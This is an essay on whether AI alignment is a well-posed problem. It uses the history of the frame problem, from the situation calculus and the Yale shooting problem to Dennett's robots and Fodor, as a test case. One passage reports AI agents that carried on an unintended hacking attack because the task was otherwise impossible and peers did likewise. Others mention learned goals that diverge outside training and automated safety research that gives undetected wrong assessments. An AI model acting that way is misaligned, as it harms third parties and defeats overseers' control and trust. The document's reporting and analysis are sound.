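# Is AI Alignment a Well-Posed Problem? The Frame Problem as a Test Case

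## What does it mean for a problem to be well posed?

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence system act as some specified people intend or value. Many researchers regard it as a hard open problem in their field. Others think that it is not a single problem, that nobody has stated it clearly enough for an answer to exist, or that it will go away as the technology improves. They disagree about whether alignment is what mathematicians call a well-posed problem, which roughly means that it is clear what would count as a solution and that a solution could exist. From 1969 onwards, AI researchers and later philosophers argued in much the same way about a puzzle called the frame problem, and that argument has gone on long enough to produce results.

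### Hadamard's conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the strict sense of the term in 1902. It applies to problems in which one starts from data and computes something else, such as the temperature of a metal bar an hour from now, given its temperature at this moment. Such a problem is well posed if it meets three conditions:

- a solution exists;
- there is only one;
- the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

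Even simple problems can fail uniqueness or existence. "Find two numbers that add up to 10" has infinitely many solutions. If the same two numbers must also add up to 11, the problem has no solution.

Stability requires that small changes in the data have only small effects on the solution, which matters because no measurement is exact. Speed is the rate at which position changes, so we can calculate a car's speed by differentiating a record of its position. Suppose the instrument adds an error of 0.01 sin(10,000*t*) metres to that record, with *t* in seconds. The error is never more than one centimetre, but its derivative is 100 cos(10,000*t*), so the calculated speed can be wrong by up to 100 metres per second. A more precise instrument may not give a better answer, because a position error of amplitude *a* and angular frequency *w* produces a speed error of up to *aw*, which can be enormous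 however small *a* is, if *w* is large enough. The calculated speed can therefore be useless even though the car has exactly one speed at each moment.

The usual remedy is to add a constraint. The tremor in the example would require the car to accelerate at a million metres per second squared, which no car does, so we can limit its acceleration and braking to 10 metres per second squared. Over any stretch longer than a twentieth of a second, two paths that obey this limit and stay within a centimetre of each other differ in speed by less than one metre per second. The difference shrinks to zero as the paths come together, so the problem is stable again. Mathematicians routinely use this method, called regularisation, and medical scanners depend on it to reconstruct the inside of a body from X-rays. Adding a condition can also make a solution unique. Many pairs of numbers add up to 10, but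 only 5 and 5 have the smallest sum of squares.

A problem can therefore be ill posed even when the quantity sought is real, as the car's speed was. But the constraint came from general knowledge about cars rather than from the data, and the answer is only as good as that knowledge. In a crash, a car decelerates far faster than the assumed limit, so the constrained method would smooth the crash out of the record. When someone makes an ill-posed problem solvable, it is worth asking where the constraint came from and what it rules out.

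Few problems outside mathematics come with data and equations, so from here on a problem is "well posed" if people have settled what would count as a solution and one could exist. A pseudo-problem is worse than an ill-posed one. It looks like a problem but has no solution, because the question itself is faulty. For example, no extra constraint would make "What lies north of the North Pole?" answerable.

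### How problems end

The frame problem dates from 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were describing actions in mathematical logic. They needed a way to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for a wider puzzle about how a thinker finds what matters to a task without examining everything it knows. Logicians now have workable answers to the narrow question, but philosophers still disagree about the wider one.

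This history is useful for judging alignment because specialists spent decades disagreeing over whether there was one frame problem, several or none, and because its versions then met different fates. A problem can end in at least five ways, and the frame problem supplies a case, or at least an attempt, for each. (The division is a working one and has no standing in the literature.)

A problem ends most plainly when someone solves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the logical version of the frame problem "more-or-less solved". A proof that no solution exists settles a problem just as firmly, as Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 proof did for the ancient problem of squaring the circle with ruler and compass.

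To dissolve a problem is to show that nobody needs to solve it. Nineteenth-century physicists studied the properties of the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Einstein's theory of relativity did without an ether, so physicists no longer had to work out its properties. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and persistent critic of AI, hoped the frame problem could be dissolved too. Dreyfus traced it to the assumption that minds work by reasoning over stored, sentence-like descriptions of the world, and expected it to disappear under a better account of the mind. This remained a hope because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus did not explain how a mind that fits the better account works out what is relevant.

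Reframing replaces a problem with a differently stated one that is meant to capture what mattered in the original. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor did this when they turned a difficulty about logical formulae into one about belief and relevance. Dennett later admitted that he had appropriated the AI researchers' term, but he still held that they had discovered "a new, deep epistemological problem". Anyone who cared about the original problem can object that the new one is about something else.

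A problem may split when several versions of it are in circulation. The encyclopedia separates the logical question in the frame problem from a computational one (how to work out the consequences of an action without checking everything the action does not affect), an epistemological one about relevance, and a metaphysical one about what justifies assuming that most things stay as they are. "The frame problem is solved" can then be true of one part and false of another, and people who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different parts.

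People may also stop working on a problem. Those who build situated robots, which respond directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning over logical descriptions, do not deal with the logical frame problem in their work. Abandoning a problem is different from dissolving it, though the two can look alike. Someone who claims to have dissolved a problem must show that nothing was lost with it, but a field can abandon a problem because funding ran out or fashions changed.

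### What alignment is

Alignment is commonly defined as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives this definition and traces the modern concern to a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose had better make certain it is "the purpose which we really desire".

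That "or" covers several different targets. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 analysis Großmann cites, distinguished five things a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For example, a traveller might instruct an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Rome. The traveller presumably intends to arrive before Monday's meeting, but the cheapest flight may land too late. The traveller would also prefer not to leave at four in the morning, has an interest in not flying at all with an ear infection, and may hold values that favour taking the train. An assistant can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. Another proposal is to align systems with principles that people reach through a fair process.

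In the narrower of its two common senses, misalignment is a departure from such a target. Großmann gives the recent example of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident and classed it as misalignment. The AI agents recognised that no one had intended the attack, but carried on. One of them gave as its reasons that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. In the broader sense, people also call a system misaligned when its behaviour turns out to be harmful, whatever its makers intended.

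Engineers already work on alignment without agreement on the target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to generate the feedback instead. Both methods leave known problems unsolved. For instance, the reward may fail to express what the designers wanted, or a model may learn a goal that matches theirs in training but differs elsewhere.

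Opinions on the state of the problem differ widely. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that trying to solve alignment is misguided because it is not well defined, concrete versions of it are not solvable, and solving it would not be enough to prevent harm. Part of the argument is that human values do not determine a unique target, which is close to a failure of Hadamard's uniqueness condition. Großmann does grant that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. This resembles an ill-posed mathematical problem that becomes solvable once someone adds a constraint, and it raises the question of what the restriction leaves out.

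*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that aligning a superintelligent system is an "important, unsolved research problem" and so a solution is at least worth looking for. It warns that AI agents doing this research could produce safety assessments with systematic errors that nobody detects, and so persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. If that is right, recognising a solution is a separate difficulty from having one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on how hard the task is, and cites the AI company Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

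Some of the other endings also have advocates. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues for a split. In interviews summarised in *analyze transcripts*, AI researchers disagreed about whether the argument for an alignment problem was valid. Some doubters expected normal AI development to solve the problem, and some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too.

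### What AI researchers think of it

The largest body of evidence on how AI researchers see alignment is now dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before. A random subset of them read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, since nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a delivery system told only to minimise travel time may waste fuel or endanger pedestrians.

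Grace and colleagues then asked whether this argument points at an important problem. Of the 1,322 who answered, 41% called it very important and 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that another 32% thought it moderately important, 9% thought it real but unimportant, and 5% thought it "not a real problem". Most (57%) also rated it harder than other problems in AI. When asked how valuable it was to work on at the time compared with those problems, 31% said more valuable, 30% said less, and 39% said about the same.

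So in 2023 very few researchers were willing to call alignment a pseudo-problem outright. This is some evidence that the problem is real, though weaker than it may seem. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, although Grace and colleagues looked for response bias and found none large enough to matter much. Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the same survey. The aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans by 2047 when respondents were asked about every task, but not until 2116 when they were asked about every occupation. Respondents could also agree that an argument "points at" an important problem without agreeing that anyone has stated the problem well. They could consistently regard alignment as real, very hard and still too vague to work on.

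*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, gives a different impression. It collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 and included an open question about the one thing that most worried each researcher. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of the answers and existential risk 3%, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O’Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation with a focus on existential risk. Their criticism of its framing also has some force for its alignment question, since respondents read the case for the problem, and no case against it, just before rating it.

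Still, the two results are compatible, because someone can think alignment is very important and fear criminals more. The 4% also depends on what the coders counted as alignment. They counted worries about opaque "black box" models (3.8%) and unreliable performance (4.0%) separately, and a researcher with a broader idea of alignment might have included some of those answers.

Whether a problem is well posed also depends on who has heard of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found that 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. Respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control. The first camp knew less of the safety literature. Safety researchers' average agreement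 that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics. The sample is small, with about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The correlation between knowledge and concern also does not show which causes the other, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

There are few more recent figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round of the Grace survey, with results still to come. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In October 2023, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the questions differ too much for a close comparison.

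People can be alarmed by a problem without judging whether it has a solution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how severe each risk was, but not how tractable it was to reduce. According to the study, a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively mitigate might call for restricting deployment, a moratorium on frontier development or adaptation by society, while a moderate risk that is easy to fix calls for a different response.

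## What was the original frame problem, and was it solved?

In the 1960s John McCarthy wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in mathematical logic, that a course of action would achieve its goal. Such a program needs formulae that describe how actions change the world. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) developed a notation for these formulae, the situation calculus, and encountered the frame problem while trying it out.

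### The situation calculus

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so the program works with a few facts about each situation. Some of these facts concern what McCarthy and Hayes called fluents, which are properties that can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a given place. They wrote result(*p*, *σ*, *s*) for the situation that results when person *p* carries out action *σ* in situation *s*. Later authors shortened this to do(*a*, *s*), where *a* is the action.

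This is enough to describe what an action does. For example, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key. The result of an action is itself a situation, so a second action can start from there, and a program can reason about a whole plan.

The trouble arose from a plan for a telephone call, in which one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes assumed that the caller has a telephone and a telephone book, that the book lists the number, and that the other person is at home. They added the rules that anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it, and that anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home gets into conversation with that person.

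The plan obviously works, but the proof fails. The rule about dialling requires that, at the moment of dialling, the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home. The assumptions only cover the moment before the caller opens the book, so they don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear.

McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding conditions to the rule about looking up numbers, so that it also covered people staying where they are and keeping what they have. They admitted that these conditions were "quite ad hoc". A longer plan would need many more, and they estimated that *n* actions and *m* properties might require *mn* of them. The name "frame problem" is connected to one of the remedies they sketched. A programmer would attach a group of properties to a "frame" and describe each action by the properties it changes, and the program would treat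 the others as unchanged. Assignment in a programming language works this way, changing one variable and leaving the rest alone.

### Counting the frame axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler example with two actions, painting and moving, and one formula for the effect of each:

- after the action Paint(*x*, *c*), object *x* has colour *c*;
- after the action Move(*x*, *p*), object *x* is at place *p*.

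Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We can prove that A ends up in the garden, but not that it ends up blue. It was blue after the painting, and the formulae leave open whether the move changed its colour. Two frame axioms close the gap:

- if *x* has colour *c* before Move(*x*, *p*), it still has that colour afterwards;
- if *x* is at place *p* before Paint(*x*, *c*), it is still there afterwards.

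The axiom about moving lets us prove the missing conclusion that A is blue. We do not need the axiom about painting to work out the final state, because the move determines where A ends up. If A were moved first and then painted, we would need that axiom to prove that A was still in the garden.

Two frame axioms are easy to write, but the number needed grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of properties. With 20 actions and 50 properties, there are 1,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 pairs are effects and the other 960 each need a frame axiom. Another action that changes two properties would add 48 more. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give the general figure as about twice the number of actions times the number of properties, because they count one axiom for a property staying true and another for it staying false.

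A computer can easily store 960 formulae. It is harder for someone to think of them all and for the program to reason with them efficiently. If the author forgets one, a sound plan may become unprovable, as happened with the telephone call.

For Brachman and Levesque, a solution would be a systematic procedure that generates all the frame axioms from the formulae about effects, preferably in a compact form. They already had an answer when they wrote this, but the "frame" proposal of 1969 had much the same aim of describing what an action changes without having to state separately what stays the same. So researchers could recognise a solution to this version of the problem before they had one.

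### Why ordinary logic is not enough

The obvious approach is to replace the 960 axioms with one rule, the law of inertia, under which a property stays as it is unless something is known to change it. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor later questioned whether anything justifies this rule.) Logicians had difficulty expressing the "unless" formally.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that new premises never remove an old conclusion. Suppose a program uses the law of inertia to conclude that A is still blue after the move, and is then told that the mover put A down in an open pot of red paint. The program should withdraw its conclusion, but monotonicity prevents this. Writing the exception into the rule does not help much, because the possible exceptions are endless and the program would have to prove that none of them applied before it could conclude anything about A's colour.

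In the late 1970s several researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) formalises the common assumption that the only objects with a certain property are those that can be shown to have it. McCarthy applied this method to the frame problem in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986).

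We label a case "abnormal" when an action changes a property. A single axiom then covers persistence: if a property holds before an action, and is not abnormal with respect to that action in that situation, it still holds afterwards. With this axiom alone, we would still have to prove that each case is not abnormal. Circumscription addresses this by keeping abnormality to a minimum. A model is a way the world could be that is consistent with all the axioms. Circumscription discards any model that has all the abnormalities of another model and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is true in every remaining model.

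A model where A loses its blue colour on the way to the garden contains an abnormality that no axiom requires. Circumscription discards that model, so the program can conclude that A is blue. If someone adds the fact about the pot of paint, every model must contain the abnormality, and the program correctly stops drawing that conclusion.

### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy tried this on a small world of blocks that could be painted and moved, and hoped that in every minimal model painting would leave positions alone and moving would leave colours alone. It turned out that some minimal models broke this rule. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed what was wrong with a much simpler example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. It has four axioms:

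- a person is alive at the start;
- loading a gun makes it loaded;
- shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, and is abnormal with respect to their being alive;
- a property persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots another person. No axiom links waiting to any change, so the gun should still be loaded after the wait and the victim should die.

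We reach this result by working forwards. After the loading, the person is alive and the gun is loaded. Nothing forces an abnormality during the wait, so we assume there is none, and both facts persist. Firing the loaded gun then forces one abnormality, and the person dies.

Hanks and McDermott then worked backwards from the end. Nothing had yet required them to treat the shot as abnormal, so they assumed that it was normal and that the person survived. A loaded gun would have made the shot abnormal, so the gun must have been unloaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is also an abnormality.

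| Moment | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Person alive | Person alive |
| After loading | Person alive, gun loaded | Person alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Person alive, gun loaded | Person alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Person dead | Person alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive, during the shot | Being loaded, during the wait |

Both models satisfy all four axioms, and each contains one abnormality. No model can have fewer, because the shot is abnormal if the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and the wait is abnormal if the gun is no longer loaded. Neither model's abnormality is included in the other's, so circumscription keeps both models, and we can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead.

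Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, Raymond Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own. They concluded that all three were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

One possible repair is to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, a criterion that Yoav Shoham called chronological minimality. It excludes the mysterious unloading, because the abnormality in the expected model comes later. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a form of circumscription that could express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott replied that the preference then determined the conclusions. Someone had to decide which conclusions were right before finding a formula that produced them, and other kinds of default reasoning would need other criteria.

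The preference for late changes is also sometimes wrong. In the stolen car problem, which *Reasoning about Action* (2011) traces to Henry Kautz, an owner parks a car and later finds it gone. The preference implies that the car was stolen just before the owner came back, but nothing in the story supports that.

### Reiter's solution

Other researchers returned to classical logic and listed what could explain each change, rather than what each action leaves unchanged. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) credits Andrew Haas with the approach and gives the example of a robot holding an object. If the robot is holding it in one situation and not in the next, then the action in between was putting it down. This one formula replaces many frame axioms, because it implies that the robot keeps hold of the object through every other action, such as opening a door or using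 the telephone. Schubert called such formulae explanation closure axioms.

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined them with a method by Edwin Pednault for generating frame axioms systematically. The result is a single formula for each property, called a successor-state axiom. For a property *F*, let *P*(*x*, *a*, *s*) stand for the conditions under which action *a* gives *x* the property in situation *s*, and let *N*(*x*, *a*, *s*) stand for the conditions under which it takes the property away. Then:

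*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *P*(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬*N*(*x*, *a*, *s*))

In words, *x* has the property after the action if and only if the action gave it the property, or *x* already had it and the action did not take it away. For colour this becomes:

Colour(*x*, *c*, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *a* = paint(*x*, *c*) ∨ (Colour(*x*, *c*, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*d* (*a* = paint(*x*, *d*) ∧ *d* ≠ *c*))

An object has a given colour after an action if someone has just painted it that colour, or if it already had that colour and nobody has just painted it a different one. Object A is blue after the painting because someone has just painted it blue. It is then moved to the garden. Separate axioms guarantee that actions with different names are different actions, so the move is not a painting, and A is still blue. This requires no axiom about moving and colour, because the rule applies to any action. According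 to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), Reiter regarded this generality over actions as the key to the solution.

The same method settles the Yale shooting. Loading is the only action in the story that affects whether the gun is loaded, and nothing unloads it:

Loaded(do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *a* = load ∨ Loaded(*s*)

Waiting therefore leaves the gun loaded. The unwanted model contradicts this axiom, so the only remaining model is the one in which the person dies.

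In the larger example, 50 successor-state axioms replace both the 960 frame axioms and the 40 formulae about effects. The new axioms can be short because each only has to mention the actions that affect its property. With 20 actions that change two properties each, the 50 axioms contain 40 such mentions in total. Adding another action of the same kind means amending two axioms, whereas the old method would have required 48 new ones. The saving depends on most actions leaving most properties unchanged. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* notes that the axiom for a property can become very complicated if many actions influence it, but adds that this seems unavoidable in any approach.

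The words "if and only if" limit Reiter's approach, because the axiom for colour is correct only if painting is the sole way to change a colour. Reiter has to assume that whoever writes the axioms has listed every cause of every change, which logicians call the completeness assumption. If somebody later discovers the pot of red paint, the writer cannot just add a fact about it. The new fact would contradict the old axiom, and because the logic is monotonic, it could not override that axiom, so the writer has to rewrite it. In effect, Reiter has the writer build the law of inertia into the axioms instead of the logic.

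The completeness assumption plays a similar role to the limit on a car's acceleration in the earlier example of measuring speed, although these logicians do not make the comparison. It makes the problem solvable, comes from outside the facts of the case, and excludes something that can happen. It is reasonable for a factory robot with 20 known actions but much less so for a robot in a busy street. Reiter called the method "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" in his subtitle.

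Schubert defended this style of reasoning in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*. One argument compares it with the inference that a man who falls unimpeded from the top of a skyscraper to the pavement will die, which many would accept as a deduction. But Schubert thought the best argument was that the method works in practice. Its later use supports this. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) still presents Reiter's axioms as a concise solution, and describes how others extended the situation calculus to cover what an agent knows, how long actions take, and overlapping actions. Reiter's axioms also underlie GOLOG, a programming language for controlling robots.

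Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, raised a different objection, that successor-state axioms shorten the description but not necessarily the reasoning. Suppose a program has to produce a full description of the world after each step of a ten-step plan. It must apply all 50 axioms after every step, or 500 in total, though at most 20 of those applications record a change. Thielscher called this the inferential frame problem and proposed a calculus in which the program updates a description of the whole state by removing and adding only what changes. To check just one property at the end of a plan, a program can also use Reiter's axioms to work backwards, turning a question about the final situation into one about the initial situation.

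### Two verdicts

The nonmonotonic approach recovered too. *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015) describes how a rule that Reiter proposed in 1980 went from neglect to practical use. Under this rule, called the frame default, if something has a property before an action, we conclude that it keeps the property as long as that is consistent with what else we know. If Alice is in a room and Bob comes in, we conclude that Alice is still there, since nothing contradicts it.

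Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. When they restated their example in default logic, they kept McCarthy's abnormality label and used a default to minimise it. The frame default handles the shooting correctly if the effects of actions are written as rules of inference instead of ordinary implications. The implication "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills" lets us infer from the victim's survival that the gun was unloaded, which is how the unwanted model arose. A rule of inference doesn't allow this backward step, because it only lets us infer the death once we know the gun is loaded. Hanks and McDermott were right about the axioms they examined, but wrong to claim more broadly that default logic could not represent such reasoning.

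This took time to emerge because in 1987 researchers had no software designed for reasoning with Reiter's defaults. That year others noticed that the programming language Prolog already did something close to this kind of reasoning. Prolog treats a statement as false when it fails to prove the statement, which resembles assuming something when nothing contradicts it. Later programs, called answer set solvers, could search all the sets of conclusions that a collection of defaults allows. By 2001 engineers had used a version of the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Lifschitz judges that the frame default had by then been "fully exonerated".

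Murray Shanahan had reached a similar verdict in 1997, as the title of his *Solving the Frame Problem* suggests. He and Lifschitz both worked on solutions, so they had some stake in calling the problem solved. But a sceptic can test the claim by giving a solver the facts about Alice and Bob, or about the gun, and seeing whether the right answer comes out.

### What remained hard

These solutions work best when a single agent does one thing at a time and each action has a short list of direct effects. Real actions often have indirect effects too, and logicians call the task of representing them the ramification problem. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon also moves. But under an axiom that an object's position changes only when someone moves that object, the spoon would stay in the cupboard. Adding a clause about containers would fix this case, but trays,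 trailers and anything tied to a string would need clauses of their own.

A programmer would more naturally write one general fact, that things inside a container are where the container is, and let the program work out the rest. But such a fact implies effects that nobody has listed, which makes the completeness assumption false, as *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes. The Shuttle engineers had this difficulty because flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and everything else follows from how the system is wired. According to Lifschitz, they chose the frame default because it let them describe actions in these two stages, whereas extending explanation closure to do so was not straightforward.

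Simultaneous actions cause another kind of problem. If one person lifts the left end of a tray of soup, the soup spills, unless another person lifts the right end at the same time. So the combined effect of two actions is not always the sum of their separate effects. Even the axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour is false if someone paints the object while it is being carried. McCarthy and Hayes saw in 1969 that they would need to describe processes running in parallel. The version of the situation calculus that Brachman and Levesque teach still cannot express two actions at once, hidden actions by someone else, or continuous change. Its solution to the frame problem also requires every action to have a definite outcome. Researchers have since developed extensions for many of these cases, but the extensions need more complicated axioms.

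The remaining difficulty, the qualification problem, is specifying what must be true for an action to work. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could prevent their example telephone call from working. Someone might have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller might be blind, the telephone company might have printed the wrong number, the other person might have got a telephone only recently or might suddenly be incapacitated, or the system might be out of order. They could add an exception for each, but they could think of as many more obstacles as they liked.

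Reiter's framework deals with this by making another assumption of completeness. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing else, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. But an object glued to the floor can meet all three conditions. McCarthy designed circumscription with the qualification problem in mind, so that a program could assume an action would work unless it had information to the contrary. The program can then plan the call without first proving that the telephone system works. But someone still has to specify what information would count against that assumption. Without a rule connecting a broken telephone system to failed calls, the program would predict a conversation even after being given the information that the system was down.

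## How did philosophers turn the frame problem into a problem about relevance?

In the solutions described so far, a person decides which actions, properties and obstacles the program has to know about. Philosophers took up the frame problem because nobody makes that choice for people. Someone who goes to the kitchen to make a sandwich knows a huge number of things but uses only a few of them, without spending hours sorting through the rest.

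Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, describe the frame problem from two perspectives. It can be seen from outside a robot, as the designer's problem of finding good formulae and procedures, or from inside, as the robot's problem of revising its beliefs correctly and quickly whenever something happens. Hayes had already touched on the inside view in 1973, with the example of a child who moves one toy block and knows that the others have stayed put. Philosophers were mostly interested in the inside view, and by 1987 Fodor was equating the frame problem with "the problem of how the cognitive mind works".

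### Dennett's three robots

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay from the early 1980s, introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. R1 knew where the bomb was, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. Its failure shows that a robot can have all the facts it needs and still not draw the conclusion that matters. Overlooking this side effect is another example of the ramification problem, which Dennett also found in a planning method from 1971. A robot using that method could carry a plate to the table and conclude that the turkey on it was still in the kitchen.

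The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just as it begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. R1D1's conclusions are all true, but any action has endless consequences, and R1D1 deduces them in no useful order and has no reason to stop. A faster computer would only deduce more of them before the explosion.

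The last robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to think of each consequence and examine it before dismissing it, which is the work it was supposed to avoid. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on a similar difficulty in logic. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so adding axioms about relevance doesn't stop a program from deriving anything it could derive before, but lets it also derive that much of this is irrelevant.

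Dennett wanted a robot that ignores most of what it knows without examining it first. He does not discuss programs that reason backwards from a goal, as Reiter's axioms allow. Such a program would do better than R1D1. If its goal is an undamaged battery, and it knows that explosions damage whatever is nearby, it will work out where the bomb ends up and derive nothing about the walls. But it will check only for the dangers that someone has written into its axioms. Fire, water and thieves would each need an entry, so the qualification problem returns.

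### Was it a new problem?

Dennett argued that AI researchers could find a problem philosophers had missed for generations because philosophers explained thinking in terms of what thoughts mean. Suppose a parent spanks a child each time she reaches for a cookie, and she stops reaching. A follower of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume might say that the idea of the cookie now calls up the idea of pain, so the child refrains. Dennett asked why the idea of pain makes her refrain rather than recite poetry. The answer seems obvious to anyone who knows what pain is, but an engineer would still have to build something that behaves accordingly. Because a computer starts with no knowledge, someone has to supply even the fact that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle.

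Dennett distinguishes the frame problem from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies our expectations about things we have not yet observed. He imagines that R1D1 has solved induction completely and has the correct probability for everything. It believes that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that the door opens outwards with probability 0.5, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. R1D1 still has to find the belief about the bomb among the rest before time runs out. In Dennett's phrase, "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right moment. The philosopher James Fetzer nevertheless maintained that the frame problem was a case of the problem of induction, since both concern which inferences about the future are justified. Dennett's example is hard to fit into that view, because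 the robot gets blown up even though all its beliefs are justified.

Dennett suggested a minimal goal, though he offered no solution. A robot that makes midnight snacks should be "surprised" to find that someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected something else, and it can expect the right things only by using what it knows.

McCarthy agreed with most of the essay in his reply, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). His main criticism was that an agent needs a mechanism as well as knowledge, because knowledge alone will not make it act. He also pointed out that the programs of the day worked in a narrow field because their makers had carefully adjusted the facts in them, and that adding another true fact could make them draw false conclusions.

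McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow question and liked "prediction problem", a name he credited to Drew McDermott, for the general one. Philosophers went on using "frame problem" for both. McCarthy also agreed with McDermott that nonmonotonic logic had essentially solved the narrow problem. This was premature, because McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem the following year. But the distinction between the two problems has held up, since logicians later repaired the narrow solution without a theory of relevance.

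### Fodor's argument

Fodor turned the difficulty into an argument that computation could not explain the most important part of the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he divided the mind into modules and a central system. A module, such as vision, can use only its own limited store of information, so two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. The central system decides what to believe and can draw on everything the person knows.

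Fodor compared the central system to science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. He called thinking that works this way isotropic. "Our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote. In 2012, for example, physicists reported that the rings of Japanese cedars held traces of a burst of radiation that came from space around 774. Fodor also called the central system's thinking Quineian, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for any one belief depends on how it fits with all the others taken together.

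The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people decide what to believe, anything they know may turn out to matter.
2. How well supported a belief is depends on the whole set of their beliefs.
3. A computation can finish in a reasonable time only if it works with a limited body of information.
4. No limit fixed in advance is safe, because the information that matters may lie outside it.
5. People nevertheless reach sensible beliefs quickly.
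6. Therefore the central system does not work by any kind of computation that we understand.

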